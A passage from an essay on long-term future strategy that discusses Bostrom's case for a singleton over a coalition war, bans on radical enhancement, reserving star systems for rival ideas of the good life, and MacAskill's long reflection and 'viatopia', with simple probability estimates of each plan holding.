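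| Refusing radical enhancement | Everyone who could enhance people or build successors | Permanently |
| Reserved resources | Every power strong enough to seize them | Permanently |
| Long reflection | Everyone who could take an irreversible step | Until the reflection ends |

Bostrom calls the coalition a "detour". He doubts that all the eudaemonic agents would be on one side if property rights broke down and a general war began. Rival alliances would compete for anyone useful, including some music lovers. Advanced agents might also commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting their partners scan their minds and control their motives. Music lovers who had made a good bargain with the winners would be safe forever, because the winners couldn't go back on it. But the war would waste lives and resources, and someone might use a weapon that killed everyone. Since the victorious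 alliance would in effect be a singleton, Bostrom thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

A ban on radical enhancement would have to cover artificial minds as well as altered humans, since unfeeling machines could outcompete people who had never changed. Bostrom doubts that a world of many independent powers could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. If each of 200 countries independently had a 1 percent chance of breaking the ban in a given decade, the chance that all of them kept it would be only about 13 percent. A ban that did hold forever would be a crunch on his view. He prefers to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Here, that might mean learning which minds are conscious before learning how to copy minds cheaply.

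Reserving resources for different ways of life, for instance by giving each its own group of stars, would let them continue side by side and guard against being wrong about value. Suppose ten ideas of a good life are equally plausible, but only one is right and a future built on any other would be worthless. A singleton that imposes one idea everywhere has a 10 percent chance of securing all the possible value and a 90 percent chance of securing none. Giving each idea an equal reserve is certain to secure a tenth. The expected value is the same, but reserves rule out total loss, and people who could visit other reserves might learn from them and move. If nobody learned anything, a totalist would still count nine tenths of the value as lost. Reserves also need either a strong defense or an authority that enforces their boundaries. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might keep a variety of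 societies within it to guard against its own mistakes.

MacAskill and Ord have promoted the idea of a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then debates what a good future would be. In a 2026 Forethought essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill treats this as one version of "viatopia", a state of society from which we could steer toward an excellent future without yet knowing what it looks like. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career. *Why viatopia is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to begin, a global constitutional convention that could put off the big decisions and then extend itself whenever the delegates found more to consider. According to the post, people who wouldn't sign up for a full program of reflection might agree to this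 intermediate step.

A long reflection requires much less agreement than a permanent constitution does, because people can postpone the question of what is valuable. But everyone has to wait. One group that launched self-copying probes early could start a race to settle other star systems while the others were still deliberating. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone takes an irreversible step, the reflection has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years.

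An authority strong enough to make everyone wait might be unwilling to step down afterwards. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. A world government that could secure its position for a few decades might use them to work out how to secure it for a few centuries. The convention's delegates would therefore have to decide how the reflection ends, and who can enforce that ending, before they gave anyone the power to protect the reflection.
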